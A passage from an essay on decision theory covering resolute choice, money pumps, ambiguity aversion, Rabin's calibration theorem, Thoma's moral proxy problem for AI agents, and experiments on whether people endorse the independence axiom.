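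The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). By the principal's initial standards, it is the best of the three ways of choosing. The resolute chooser keeps her million, while the sophisticated chooser pays for the same plan and the naive chooser abandons it.

The difficulty is explaining what happens at the second stage, when she would rather gamble. Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolution in the literature, three of them given by McClennen at different times, and rejects all six.

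On the simplest account, she follows the plan even though she prefers not to. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against a preference that accounts for everything she cares about. She adopted the plan to get A instead of B, but at the second stage she is choosing between a million and a gamble she likes more, so that reason no longer applies.

Alternatively, adopting a plan may change her preferences so that she no longer wants the gamble. She then avoids the money pump, but only by giving up the preferences the argument was directed against.

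On a third account, adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it, just as Odysseus could not leave the mast his crew had tied him to. Gustafsson replies that people can clearly still break a plan they have made. If she can bind herself to the plan, the original tree left out that option, and a new version can include it at a price high enough to make it unattractive.

She might instead have a second-order preference for being steadfast, or care about sticking to her plans. Gustafsson thinks the second-order preference reduces to caring about her plans, because her preferences are supposed to cover everything that matters to her. He asks why she should care at the second stage about a plan that no longer has a purpose, and compares this to caring about a sunk cost. On the last account, she follows a plan unless she prefers to depart from it, and here she does.

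These objections are strong against anyone who claims that resolution has no drawbacks. The objection to the first account is less decisive, because it assumes that only the agent's second-stage preference counts at the second stage. Defenders of resolution deny this, because she also has a preference about the whole plan and can think it reasonable to act on that one. The pump gives her a reason to do so, but it doesn't show which preference she should act on.

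### The forum debate

The same dispute appears in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. The essay argues from Hammond's theorem that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, since a resolute chooser can violate the axiom and lose nothing. It originally said that sophisticated choosers were safe too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that they sometimes settle for a plan that is worse than another available one whatever happens, which counts as a money pump on the usual definition. The essay now includes a correction accepting his point.

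Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute chooser must either act against her preferences or change them. The author replied with the example of an investor who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over the long run. Her preference is about the whole course of her investments and favours the same action at every stage, so she never has to act against it or change it.

Several commenters doubted that the investor violates independence, because with bets that multiply her wealth she acts just like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The author accepted this for such bets but not for others. Even if he is right about the others, the answer works for a principal who wants the gamble when she reaches the second stage only if she has the kind of preference that Machina describes.

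"Updateless" agents choose at the start a policy that covers every possible observation, and then follow it. The essay quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who says that every argument for utility he knows assumes that people stop caring about possibilities once they observe that these did not happen. An updateless agent keeps caring about them, but as one commenter replied, it can still satisfy independence when it chooses between policies. Updatelessness therefore removes one argument for independence but does not give a reason to violate it.

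### Refusing free information

Free information can't make an expected-utility maximizer worse off by her own standards. Whatever she learns, she can still choose what she would have chosen without the information. Her best choice after learning it has at least as much expected utility as that original choice, and this remains true when we average over everything she might learn.

This fails for the principal who squares probabilities. Suppose she is choosing between A and B on the hundred tickets, and a clerk offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she will want the gamble, and otherwise she gets a million either way. With the answer she therefore ends up with B, worth 0.9901, when without it she would choose A, worth 1, so she would pay the clerk up to $9,900 not to tell her.

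She is like a version of Savage's businessman who would buy the property whoever won the election, but refuses to buy before it. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, the formal sure-thing principle is equivalent to this sort of case-by-case reasoning. That is why a principal who violates it can dislike news.

A resolute principal has no reason to silence the clerk. She can listen to the answer and take A anyway.

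### News about an ambiguous urn

When some chances are ambiguous, news can make even a bet with a known chance less attractive. Suppose the principal has a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from a half-red, half-black urn is red. A second ball is drawn from another urn, where the proportion of red, $q$, is unknown but lies between ¼ and ¾. She uses the maxmin rule, so she values her bet as a ½ chance of $100.

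Somebody now offers to tell her whether the two balls have the same colour. The probability that they match is ½ whatever $q$ is. If they match, the chance that the first ball is red is ½$q$ divided by ½, which is $q$. If they don't match, it is $1-q$. Both range from ¼ to ¾, so if she updates each of her distributions by Bayes' rule, the value of her bet falls from ½ to ¼ whichever answer she hears. This widening of a known chance into a range is called dilation.

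A dealer can exploit this by announcing that he will tell her whether the balls match and then offer her a known 40% chance of $100 in exchange for her bet. She can see that she would accept after either answer, so she pays him $1 to say nothing and leave. She could have kept her bet for free by listening and then refusing the exchange.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that the problem doesn't depend on the maxmin rule. They consider anyone who would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. They assume that her preferences are complete and transitive, and that once she learns something, she ignores what her bets would have paid in the cases it rules out.

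If the balls match, the two bets on red win or lose together, so she must be indifferent between them, and likewise for the two bets on black. If they don't match, unknown red wins exactly when known black does. Suppose that in this case she finds known black at least as good as known red. Then she finds unknown red at least as good too, so she loses her original preference for known red over unknown red whichever answer she gets. If instead she prefers known red to known black, then by the same reasoning she loses her preference for known black over unknown black. So she knows before she hears the answer that she will lose one of her two original preferences.

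According to Elga and Gustafsson, a chooser who foresees her own reversal in this way is always exposed to a money pump. Their argument matters because Al-Najjar and Weinstein used a naive chooser as their example and accepted that sophisticated choice avoids clearly worse plans. The assumption about ignoring excluded cases is weaker than the sure-thing principle, and many theories that reject that principle are consistent with the assumption. But the assumption is a form of separability, so anyone who follows Machina will reject it.

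The principal could also keep to her plan by updating differently. In Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, she planned to bet on black or yellow but switched to red when she learned that the ball was not yellow. She would have stayed with black if she had updated only the distributions in which black was at least as likely as red. But the news gives her no reason to discard the other distributions, so she would be choosing her beliefs to suit her plan.

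The smooth model specifies what she should believe more precisely than the maxmin rule, under which both compositions stay in her set. In the example with two equally likely compositions, "not yellow" is three times as likely if the urn has no yellow balls as if it has no black ones, so her probability for the urn with no yellow balls rises from ½ to ¾. Even so, with $\varphi$ as the square root, red is now worth 0.683 to the smooth principal and black only 0.612, so she switches as well.

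### When an agent carries out the plan

An agent that acts for the principal has to adopt one of the three ways of choosing, even if nobody intends it to. If it always follows her latest instruction, it makes her a naive chooser, and it would place both orders with the first dealer and pay both fees. If it predicts her later instructions and knows that it will obey them, it would buy the second dealer's protection. If it carries out the original plan and ignores what she says at the second stage, it keeps her million and pays neither dealer.

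That third policy is much easier for a machine than for a person. A person has to resist the gamble when it is offered, whereas the agent can lack any instruction to take it. Gustafsson's point about Odysseus still holds, since handing the decision to an agent adds an option that the original tree left out. The agent doesn't make her preferences any more rational. But if she can bind herself for free before a dealer arrives, he can't charge her for doing so, and the pump is no longer a practical danger.

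The conflict remains, however, because the principal may object at the second stage. She tells the agent that she wants the gamble, but it takes the $1 million, which is worse for her by her present ranking. The sums involved are very unequal. At the start, she would pay at most $9,900 to have the agent hold to the plan. At the second stage, if her utility rises evenly between $1 million and $5 million, she would want about $3.6 million for certain in place of the gamble, but the agent has given her only $1 million.

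This difference doesn't prove that the later preference should override the earlier one. There is only an 11% chance that she will reach the second stage, and at the start she has already taken account of everything that could happen there. But the difference does give the agent good reason to show her both figures before she commits. It could tell her that she will probably ask for the gamble if the ticket is one of the first eleven, and ask whether it should grant that request.

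If she says no, her objection at the second stage is the one she foresaw and told the agent to disregard, so the agent has her considered authority to take the million. Her earlier answer doesn't cover an objection made for some other reason. If she has since discovered that she needs $5 million for an operation, for example, her prediction didn't account for that need.

If nobody asked her at the start whether the plan should bind her, the agent should follow her later instruction. She will live with the result, and the plan's advantage was a certainty that she valued before the draw. Overriding her would hold her to a commitment she never made. She may occasionally lose a fee to a dealer as a result, but that is a smaller wrong than refusing her request.

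The agent also has to decide whether to hold to the plan or follow her later preference before it starts looking things up. If it will hold to the plan, it can safely find out whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it will follow her later preference, and would have to tell her the answer or act on it, then by her standards at the start it would do better not to find out.

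## Many small risks and many copies of one agent

So far the principal has faced one decision at a time, even when it came in stages. Over a lifetime people take many unrelated risks, and some refuse a single bet that they would gladly take a hundred times. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson recalls offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They could name either side, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

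He gains $5,000 on average from the hundred bets. He loses money overall only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer, and Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, puts the chance of that at about 1 in 2,300. The chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 1 in 62,000.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer can't refuse one bet and accept a hundred of them if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the hundred might bring him to. Suppose he has played 99 tosses. Whatever he has won or lost, he would rather not play the last one, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. The same reasoning removes the 99th toss, then the 98th, until none are left. Each step relies on the sure-thing principle, as Savage's businessman does when he decides before the election.

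The proof shows that one of the two attitudes must be given up, but not which one. Samuelson kept the refusal of the single bet and concluded that his colleague should refuse the hundred bets as well. He thought people mistakenly treat a tiny chance of a large loss as zero. Rabin thinks that refusing the hundred bets would be absurd, and that the theory is wrong about why people refuse the single bet.

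### Why curved utility can't explain the refusal

Rabin's earlier example, in which refusing small bets commits someone to refusing hugely favourable ones, is an instance of his calibration theorem. The theorem applies to any utility function for wealth that increases but never curves upwards.

Samuelson's bet shows how this happens. Suppose the colleague would refuse it at every level of wealth. Let $b_1$ be the utility of the last hundred dollars he owns and $b_2$ the utility of the hundred before that. Let $g_1, g_2, g_3, \dots$ be the utilities of each further hundred he might gain. Refusing the bet now means that $g_1 + g_2 \le b_1$. Refusing it when he is a hundred dollars richer means that $g_3 \le g_1 - g_2$, refusing it when he is two hundred richer means that $g_4 \le g_2 - g_3$, and so on. When we add up these later refusals, the terms on the right cancel:

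$$g_3 + g_4 + g_5 + \dots \;\le\; (g_1 - g_2) + (g_2 - g_3) + (g_3 - g_4) + \dots \;\le\; g_1.$$

Everything he could gain is therefore worth at most $g_1 + g_2 + g_1$, which is no more than $b_1 + g_1$. He would also refuse the bet if he were a hundred dollars poorer, so $b_1 + g_1 \le b_2$. No gain, however large, is worth more to him than the second hundred dollars he might lose, so he must turn down any 50–50 bet that could cost him $200.

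Few people are this cautious, and ordinary utility curves don't produce such caution. The principal with the square-root utility, who refused an even bet of £5,000, would refuse a bet to win £200 or lose £100 only if she owned less than £112.50.

The argument still works if a person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth, which may be more plausible than refusing it at every level. Rabin calculates that somebody who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000 will also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when she has $340,000.

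Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports that James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj reply differently, arguing that the problem affects a utility of wealth but not a utility of income. They are right, so Rabin's theorem is not an objection to independence. But anyone who values gains and losses separately from total wealth has adopted a reference point, as in prospect theory.

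### Judging bets one at a time or together

Two attitudes from earlier sections explain the colleague's answers easily. Consider a principal who squares probabilities and values money linearly, and another who uses exact probabilities but counts each dollar lost as 2.25 times as important as a dollar gained. The table shows what Samuelson's bets are worth to each of them if she considers only the total:

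| number of bets | average gain | value if she squares probabilities | value if she is loss-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −25 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 100 | −12.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 9 | 103 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4,155 | just under 5,000 |

Both refuse one bet and accept a hundred. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the typical distance from the average grows only with the square root of that number, from $150 for one bet to $1,500 for a hundred. The extra weight on bad results therefore matters less as the number of bets grows. Loss aversion has almost no effect on the choice to take a hundred bets, because their total is hardly ever a loss.

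Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Any expected-utility maximizer with a smooth utility accepts a favourable bet if it is small enough, because a short stretch of the utility curve is almost straight. The two principals in the table need more bets rather than smaller stakes, because they would refuse a single bet of $1 against $2 just as they refuse the original.

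Rabin cites experiments from 1997 in which the more accurately people saw the overall chances of a combined gamble, the more they liked it. He also describes Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler's proposal that investors demand a high return on shares because they look at their gains and losses every year, even when they are investing for much longer.

Whether an agent views a bet in isolation matters under probability weighting too. Suppose the principal who squares probabilities is already uncertain about her finances, with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is $10,000. If she considers Samuelson's bet together with that risk, it adds so little to the spread that she values it at about $49, close to its average. So her weighting function explains why she refuses small bets only if she also ignores her other risks. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra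 and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general.

Samuelson assumed that his colleague could not withdraw partway through. Without that condition, the principal who squares probabilities has the same trouble as in the two-stage decisions. She wants the hundred bets at the start, but if she considers the last toss by itself just before it happens, she would pay up to $25 to skip it.

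### The moral proxy problem

The designer of an AI can decide a hundred similar cases at once because every copy follows the same policy, whereas usually nobody can do this when people make their own decisions. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether each copy acts on behalf of its user or the designer or regulator who controls all the copies. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

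In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally, and going to the second accident saves more lives on average (1.5 rather than 1). Thoma thinks many human coordinators would still choose the first after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

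Going to the second accident saves either two more people than the certain rescue or one fewer. This is Samuelson's bet, with lives in place of hundreds of dollars. If a designer must set one policy for a hundred independent cases, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average and has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for an individual may need to be cautious, but that one acting for the designer should be neutral about risk, since caution would almost certainly save fewer people in total.

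The coordinator and the designer hold different attitudes towards the same series of cases, but neither is inconsistent, because each holds only one. If one person held both, an expected-utility theorist could call her inconsistent and tell her to change one of them. Expected utility theory doesn't settle whether the coordinator or the designer should give way.

Thoma finds serious arguments on both sides. Users decide whether to deploy the agent, often see the harm it does and have to live with the memory. It seems unfair to hold them responsible for a choice that makes sense only as part of a policy they didn't set. People also reasonably disagree about risk, and a company or government can stay neutral by letting each user choose her own risk setting.

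But designers determine what happens across all the copies. To build a cautious agent, they would have to ignore a total they can foresee. Luck also partly determines which user's agent ever meets a dangerous situation, which is a reason to hold a group or a company responsible instead of the unlucky user.

Thoma points out that users and designers can't negotiate a policy until they agree whether they are deciding one case or thousands, so the popular answer that they share responsibility doesn't resolve this. Calling a fixed setting paternalistic doesn't help either, because that assumes the choice belonged to the user. Designers who train agents to maximize an expected score have, in effect, already taken the high-level view, usually without arguing for it.

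### Ten thousand bookings

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a booking agent, each for a different user, and each copy chooses once between a flexible fare and a cheap one. The cheap fare leaves the user $200 better off than the flexible fare if her plans hold and $100 worse off if they change. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the users' plans are independent.

If every user squares probabilities and considers only her own trip, she values the cheap fare at −$25 and prefers the flexible one. Across all users, however, cheap fares have an expected total gain of $500,000 with a standard deviation of only $15,000, so the chance of an overall loss is practically zero. If the company follows each user's preference, it is nearly certain to leave them about $500,000 worse off in total.

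But no user receives that total. About 5,000 people lose $100 each, and about 5,000 gain $200 each. A user who loses is no better off because a stranger won, so the company can't justify her loss to her by saying that the gains and losses average out.

The company could pool the gains and losses and pay everyone an equal share. Each user would then receive about $50, with a standard deviation of $1.50, and even the cautious users would value this at more than $49. Samuelson makes the same point about shipping insurance. An insurer that doubles the number of ships also doubles its largest possible loss, but each owner's risk falls when more owners share the losses. Where pooling is practical, the company doesn't have to choose between its own view and the users'.

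Nobody can pool lives this way, but we can ask what the victims in the rescue case would want. Each pair of accidents involves four people. If a person is equally likely to be any of the four, she has a 1/4 chance of survival when the team always goes to the first accident and a 3/8 chance when it always goes to the second. She either lives or dies, so under both expected utility and rank-dependent utility she prefers 3/8, however cautious she is. So the coordinator's caution about the number saved doesn't serve the victims.

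This argument for the designer's policy is better than the one from the total number of lives saved, but it depends on people not knowing which accident they will be in. People in remote areas may nearly always be the single victim, and a policy of going to the larger accident would then pass them over. Thoma deliberately sets aside questions about how risks are distributed between people, and we can't answer them by counting the lives saved.

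### Errors that every copy shares

Thoma's calculation assumes that the cases are independent. That is a strong assumption for copies of one model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes in the same circumstances.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the booking agents' forecasts have a flaw nobody has noticed. If they do, the cheap fare works out for only 20% of users; otherwise it works out for about 53%. Any one user still has an even chance overall, so her own decision is unchanged. But the company now has a 90% chance of making its users about $600,000 better off in total and a 10% chance of making them about $400,000 worse off. Adding more copies of the agent increases both sums but doesn't reduce the 10% chance of a loss.

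In the extreme case, all 10,000 bookings succeed or fail together. The total is then a single even bet to win $2 million or lose $1 million, and a designer who squares probabilities would refuse it for the same reason each user refuses her own bet. The designer may still have reason to maximize the expected total, but she can no longer say that caution is almost certain to cost more.

The company can detect some shared errors by trying the cheap fare on 100 users first. It would expect about 20 successes if the flaw is present and 53 if it is not, which are easy to tell apart. A trial does not protect against an event that affects all the copies later, such as a strike that disrupts every trip in the same week.

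### When there are too few bets

When an option's average advantage is small, it also takes more cases before that option is likely to do better in total. In a variant of Thoma's example, the team has only a 34% chance of saving the three people. Over a hundred cases, going to the second accident still saves more lives on average, 102 rather than 100, but there is about a 46% chance that it saves fewer. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 independent cases, and a rescue service may never have that many.

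A single principal usually faces far fewer risks. Thoma allows that someone who faces the same kind of risk very often may have reason to be risk-neutral about each instance. An agent that books a principal's travel for many years could reasonably treat the bookings as a series and show her the likely total. It couldn't reasonably do the same for the sale of her home or a dangerous operation.

Taking many small risks doesn't make a large one safe. Samuelson's hundred bets alone are worth $4,155 to the principal who squares probabilities. If she adds a single even bet to win $200,000 or lose $100,000, the whole collection is worth about −$20,400 to her.

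She must also be able to afford the early losses. If she has only $300 and must settle each bet as it comes, there is a one-in-eight chance that she loses the first three tosses and can't play the other 97.

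## Whether people stand by their choices on reflection

Savage first chose A and D, then thought about the hundred tickets and changed his mind. If most people would do the same, an agent could learn little from the Allais choices about what its principal wants. Since the 1960s, experimenters have explained the axioms to people, or shown them their conflicting answers, and then let them choose again.

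In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) define a person's violation of an axiom as a mistake if she would stop violating it once she understood what the axiom and her own choices imply. By this definition, someone who understands the argument about the tickets and still takes A and D has made no mistake, even if Savage was right to think her choices unreasonable.

When an experimenter shows a subject an argument against her choice, it is hard to tell whether she has understood it, because the experimenter sees only whether she changes her answer. If she keeps her answer, she may have rejected the argument or failed to follow it. If she changes it, she may agree with the argument or just want to please the experimenter.

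### Arguing with people

Kenneth MacCrimmon pioneered research on this question in 1968, when he discussed several axioms with participants in free-form conversations. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that this early work suggested people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But the samples were small, the incentives were weak or absent, and the experimenter often guided the corrections.

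In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the sure-thing principle more directly. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices, then had those who violated the principle read Savage's argument for it and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When the participants chose again, violations were still the most common pattern. The choices were hypothetical, though, and 29 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

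Bayle and colleagues cite a larger replication by Humphrey and Kruse, who paid their 147 subjects according to their choices. At first, 60 subjects violated the sure-thing principle. They then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to consistent choices. The other 87 subjects read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to violating the principle. The number of violators therefore barely changed, from 60 to 61, but only 28 people violated the principle both times.

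So the arguments changed the overall rate of violations less than they changed individual choices. At the start, the Allais pattern and its reverse were about equally common, but by the end 50 people made the Allais choices and 11 made the reverse ones. Nobody had offered an argument for the reverse pattern, and most people who gave up that pattern had just read Savage's argument.

### Letting an axiom choose

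Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the axioms before asking them about any lotteries. They showed 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, rules drawn with coloured circles. Under the rule for transitivity, for example, anyone who chose blue over orange and orange over green would automatically get blue rather than green. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. They knew the circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30, but not which lotteries.

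Six of the rules were standard axioms, including independence, and six were their opposites, such as giving green to the person in the example. The opposites were there to catch people who would accept any rule, whether to save effort or to be agreeable. Subjects accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. They accepted independence 83% of the time and its opposite 14% of the time.

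The subjects then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Three quarters of those who had accepted independence violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, people who had accepted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, against 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, the experimenters showed each subject her conflicts one at a time. She could change her lottery choices, give up the axiom, do both or do neither. Subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts, gave up the axiom in 13% and changed nothing in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in the 47% as ones that the subjects themselves considered mistaken.

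A subject who accepts a rule in this experiment trusts the principle enough to let it determine her choice between lotteries she hasn't seen. Her acceptance is therefore more informative than polite agreement with an abstract statement, especially since people generally dislike having choices made for them.

But she delegates less than it may seem. Like Savage's ticket argument, a rule such as independence only requires her choices to match. It determines one choice only after she has made another, so accepting it doesn't settle which of two conflicting choices is wrong.

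### Independence on its own

The combined figures hide large differences between the axioms. One of the six, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a person who picks one lottery out of three to pick it again when one of the other two is no longer available. Subjects who broke this axiom changed their lottery choices to fit it in 78% of conflicts, compared with 34% for the independence axiom.

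Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, focused on independence and its opposite. The opposite rule, which hardly anyone would defend, says that a person's preference between two lotteries reverses whenever both are mixed with a third. The table shows how people dealt with conflicts between the rules they chose and their lottery choices. The small remainder either made changes that did not resolve the conflict or changed both their choice of rule and their lottery choices.

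| | left the conflict | gave up the rule | changed lottery choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six axioms, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

The last two rows show that people online were about as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. If they had been correcting mistakes, we would expect a difference. It looks more as if some people bring their choices into line with whatever rule they accepted earlier.

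Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data for each axiom separately, comparing how often people revised their choices towards it and towards its opposite. They found a clear difference only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They found no evidence in the laboratory or online data that people saw their violations of the independence axiom as mistakes.

They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, but it tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it provides no direct evidence about the Allais choices. People who had accepted and violated that axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, while those who had accepted and violated the opposite rule corrected 7%. However, 51% of the participants had accepted the opposite rule, so accepting a rule in an online experiment is weak evidence that a person believes in it.

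A lack of evidence that violations are mistakes doesn't show that they are deliberate. Only 29 conflicts in the laboratory involved the opposite of independence, too few to detect a moderate difference. The online comparison is more informative because it includes 216 such conflicts.

Bayle and colleagues suggest both that people reject independence and that they can't see how it applies, because it involves mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, many of these people may be making mistakes after all, since the definition depends on what they would do if they understood.

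In the online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested participants' tendency to think past an intuitive wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for people with above-average scores. If understanding led people to accept independence, the higher scorers should have kept it more often. This is only a correlation in one sample, but it counts slightly in favour of rejecting independence.

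### Violations that people meant

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the 2022 design favoured the axioms. They thought that sensible rules looked better because they appeared next to absurd ones, and that participants had no reason to break a rule when the options were only coloured circles. In addition, only participants who had accepted an axiom could reconsider their violations of it.

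They therefore changed the design and ran it with 237 subjects, mostly students, in Bonn. They left out the absurd rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They presented the lotteries so that subjects could see what both options would pay on the same draw, and so where they might regret their choice. The display showed them this reason for violating an axiom without arguing for it. Everyone then reviewed all the relevant choices, whether or not they conflicted with an axiom.

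The experiment included branch independence, which is weaker than the full independence axiom. Under branch independence, if two lotteries give the same result with the same probability, replacing that result with another one in both lotteries must not change the preference. People who choose A and D violate this axiom. The common ratio effect doesn't violate it, so the experiment provides no evidence about that effect.

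Only 40% of the subjects accepted branch independence, compared with 82% in the 2022 experiment. Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About 70% of the violations that clearly fit one of these categories were intentional. The share was 91% for branch independence and about half for dominance.

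The visible regret doesn't seem to explain the result, since 86% of the clear-cut violations of branch independence were still intentional when 112 other subjects saw the lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities. It matters more whose violations we count. The intentional share drops from 91% to 63% when we count only people who had accepted branch independence at the start, the only kind whose revisions Nielsen and Rehbeck studied.

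Leaving out people who reject an axiom from the start makes violations look more like mistakes. But if they are included, someone who rejected the axiom, violated it and then clicked through the review without changing anything counts as an intentional violator, even if she was only tired. In 29% of the intentional cases, the person had changed her mind about the axiom by the end, which is good evidence that she had thought about it. The other cases show that many people don't want the axiom to determine their choices, but they are weaker evidence that people thought about the axiom before rejecting it.

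### Two versions of the same decision

Experimenters can also show people two versions of a decision side by side and ask whether their answers should match, without mentioning a general rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 Cornell students, who imagined choosing between safe and risky retirement investments at age 35 and again at 50. The students saw these choices in seven formats, including a decision tree, a compound lottery and a simple list of final outcomes with their probabilities.

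Benjamin and colleagues divided independence into six simpler conditions, each requiring a student to make the same choice in two of the formats. When a student's answers differed, they showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same or differently. She could then change one answer, both or neither.

Of these students, 237 returned for another session two to four weeks later. They gave inconsistent answers in 22% of the possible cases at the start and in 8% by the end of the second session. They revised inconsistent answers 46% of the time, but revised consistent ones only 2% of the time when the experimenters asked about them as a check.

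Benjamin and colleagues found one exception among the six requirements. They found no sign that reconsidering made people more likely to obey the requirement that a person's choice at a given point should not depend on whether she can see what could have happened earlier but didn't. This requirement resembles the separability premise that Machina rejects, and a principal who minds having passed up a sure million would also violate it. So these students mostly gave up inconsistencies that came from the format, but kept those that came from seeing what could have happened earlier.

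The experiment has its own weaknesses. No money depended on the choices, and students asked about two conflicting answers may have guessed that they were supposed to fix them. Their responses to questions about consistent answers show that they didn't change things at random, but don't rule out such guessing. Reconsidering made the students more consistent, but Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in average risk aversion. Their estimates of that change were noisy.

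In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) tested whether people violate the principle because they have trouble imagining one event at a time. Their experiments involved 1,164 subjects and five problems, including Ellsberg's 90-ball urn and both kinds of Allais problem. In the usual version of the urn problem, a person chooses between betting on red or yellow and betting on black or yellow, so she wins on yellow either way. In the new version, the experimenters told her that she would win if the ball was yellow, and asked whether she wanted to bet on red or black if it was not. She still chose before the draw, and the payoffs were the same.

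This change roughly halved violations in the urn and common ratio problems. In the urn problem, merely telling people that their choice mattered only if the ball wasn't yellow did not significantly reduce violations. People apparently had to imagine that case for it to affect their answers.

In the common consequence problem, about as many people started violating the principle as stopped. Esponda and Vespa had already shown participants what each ball would pay in both versions of this problem. That alone makes the Allais pattern fairly rare, so there were fewer violations for the new question to correct. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that everyone who chooses A and D would stop if they considered the right tickets separately.

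The halving in the urn problem is harder to interpret. Someone who avoids ambiguity picks the bet on black or yellow because she knows its chance of winning. A question about black alone draws attention away from this reason. If she switches, the wording affected her, but we would need to show her both versions to find out which answer she prefers to keep.

### Complicated, even without risk

Ryan Oprea offers a more radical explanation in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He compares lotteries with riskless "mirrors". Suppose five of a hundred boxes contain $100 each and the rest are empty. The lottery pays the contents of one box drawn at random, while its mirror pays the average of all the boxes, which is $5 for certain.

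Oprea compared lotteries, which pay the contents of one box drawn at random from a hundred, with "mirrors", which pay the average of all the boxes. A mirror involves no risk, so a person's attitude to risk can't affect its value, and anyone who would give up a larger sure sum for it has made an error. People nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, too highly when few boxes held money and not highly enough when most did. Prospect theory explains this pattern by the weighting of probabilities, but Oprea concludes that much of it comes from the difficulty of combining many numbers into one value.

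If he is right, much of what an agent would measure as its principal's weighting function comes from her trouble with arithmetic. She would presumably want to correct the resulting errors, as she would a wrong total on a bill.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu object that many subjects in the experiment did not understand the mirrors. A person who thinks a mirror is another lottery will value it like one. They report that many subjects made errors on the comprehension questions. Those who answered correctly mostly valued the mirrors properly but still showed the usual pattern for lotteries. The objection is serious because the argument depends on subjects knowing that the mirrors carry no risk.

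Complexity could still explain some Allais choices. When Conlisk broke the decisions into steps, far fewer people chose A and D. But people can find a decision complicated and still have a settled attitude to risk, so similar errors in two tasks wouldn't prove that the attitude is missing.

### Why the experiments disagree

The 2022 experiment and the later ones conflict less when we compare the same axioms. The 2022 finding that people mostly correct their choices pools six axioms, and it depends heavily on two that the Allais choices don't violate. When the laboratory subjects' choices conflicted with independence, they corrected those choices about a third of the time. Humphrey and Kruse, whose results seem to contradict the 2022 finding, persuaded just over half of the subjects who violated independence to switch.

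The remaining disagreement is partly about people who leave the conflict unresolved. Excluding them, people resolved about 68% of the laboratory conflicts over independence (34 out of 50) by changing their lottery choices rather than giving up the axiom. The share was about 56% online and, among people in Bonn who had accepted branch independence, about 38%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different lotteries and counted violations differently. But they all describe people who had said they wanted the axiom, and none is close to zero or 100%.

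The experiments also gave subjects different arguments. In the 2022 experiment, subjects saw what the axiom recommended but no argument for violating it. Humphrey and Kruse gave each subject an argument against their own choices, and many people on both sides found it convincing. A good argument for either position seems able to persuade a large minority.

Some people give up their Allais choices when they see the conflict and others keep them, so the evidence doesn't show that these choices are generally mistakes or that people generally endorse them. We can't tell from the averages what a particular principal would do.

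### Asking one principal

An agent would have to ask her, and it could do so by showing her the two Allais decisions on the hundred tickets, with her own answers marked, and asking whether it makes sense to her that they differ. It shouldn't rely on a general question about independence, because most of the people who accepted that axiom went on to violate it.

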